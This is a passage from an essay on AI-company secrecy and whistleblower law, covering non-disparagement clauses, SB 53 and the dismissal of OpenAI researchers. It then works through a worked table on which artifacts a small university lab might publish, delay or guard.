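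A former employee's promise not to criticize the company does not protect source code. An ordinary confidentiality agreement already forbids revealing a training recipe, so a ban on criticism only stops former employees from speaking about other things. A company that wants its staff to take real secrets seriously should probably avoid such bans for that reason too.

US securities law forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken this rule. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects confidential reports to officials and lawyers, and it gives employers a small incentive to tell employees about that protection. An employer that leaves the notice out of an employee's agreement can't claim extra damages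 or legal fees from that employee.

These federal rules mostly cover suspected breaches of the law, but an AI system can be dangerous without breaking any law. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report serious dangers as well as violations. California's SB 53 already does this for employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must provide a way to report anonymously.

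An engineer who writes training code and has no safety duties may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. Neither the Defend Trade Secrets Act nor SB 53 offers much protection to someone who sends model designs to an independent researcher, which is what OpenAI suspected its three dismissed safety researchers of doing.

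OpenAI similarly dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had sent outside researchers a document with the sensitive parts removed, and that he had earlier upset managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the warning led to his dismissal. Evidently, even someone who wants much tighter secrecy can need a safe way to complain about how a company handles it.

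### What a small laboratory could publish

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave each organisation to decide which insights to share. They suggest weighing an insight's potential for harm, the likelihood that others will discover it and the competitive situation. A small laboratory can weigh these factors for each item it holds.

Suppose a ten-person university group has trained a small model to summarise medical records. Their new way of mixing training data cuts the computing power they need by 30 percent. They think someone else has about a 10 percent chance each month of publishing the same idea.

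| Item | Value if kept private | Potential for misuse | Chance of rediscovery | Benefit of sharing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | Low | Low | High | High, as others can check the results | Publish, but hold back some questions |
| Serving code | Low | Moderate, as it may reveal flaws | High | Moderate, as others may fix and improve it | Publish after a security check |
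| Training recipe | High for a few months | Low for this model | 10% a month | High, including credit for the group | Delay by three months |
| Credentials | Essential for the group's security | Very high | Practically none | None | Guard |

The group should publish its evaluation code with the paper, because readers need to be able to reproduce a score to trust it. It should withhold some of the test questions, since developers may train later models on whatever it publishes. *How far behind are open models?* found a wider gap between open and closed models on private tests than on public ones, which is a reason to think withholding questions matters. The group should also replace any real patient records with invented ones. If the code tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the group should share the dangerous questions only with people it has vetted.

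The serving code is mostly standard engineering, and other groups can write their own. The group gains little from hiding it, and if it publishes the code, users may fix bugs for free. Before publishing, it should search the code for flaws with the best model it can afford, then fix what it finds. If the group planned to start a company around fast, cheap serving, delaying publication would make more sense.

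The recipe is the hardest item to decide on. The group could keep it private for years, but with ten people and a few GPUs it would gain far less from the recipe than a large developer would, and its reward is mainly credit for being first. Waiting three months would let the group finish a second paper, with a 27 percent risk that somebody else publishes first. That risk rises to 47 percent at six months and 72 percent at a year.

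The delay would have to be longer, or permanent, if the recipe made a model much better at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods applied after pretraining, because they are cheap and could let a few people strengthen a model that anyone can download. A university should still be slow to accept a permanent restriction, because US export rules generally exempt research that its authors are free to publish, and a promise of secrecy can end the exemption. The group might then need a licence to show certain code to a foreign student.

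Credentials should always stay secret, because nobody learns anything from reading a random key and no rival will rediscover it. This group could still publish an old key by accident in the history of the evaluation code. It can avoid this by publishing a fresh copy of the files without the history and replacing every key the old repository ever contained.
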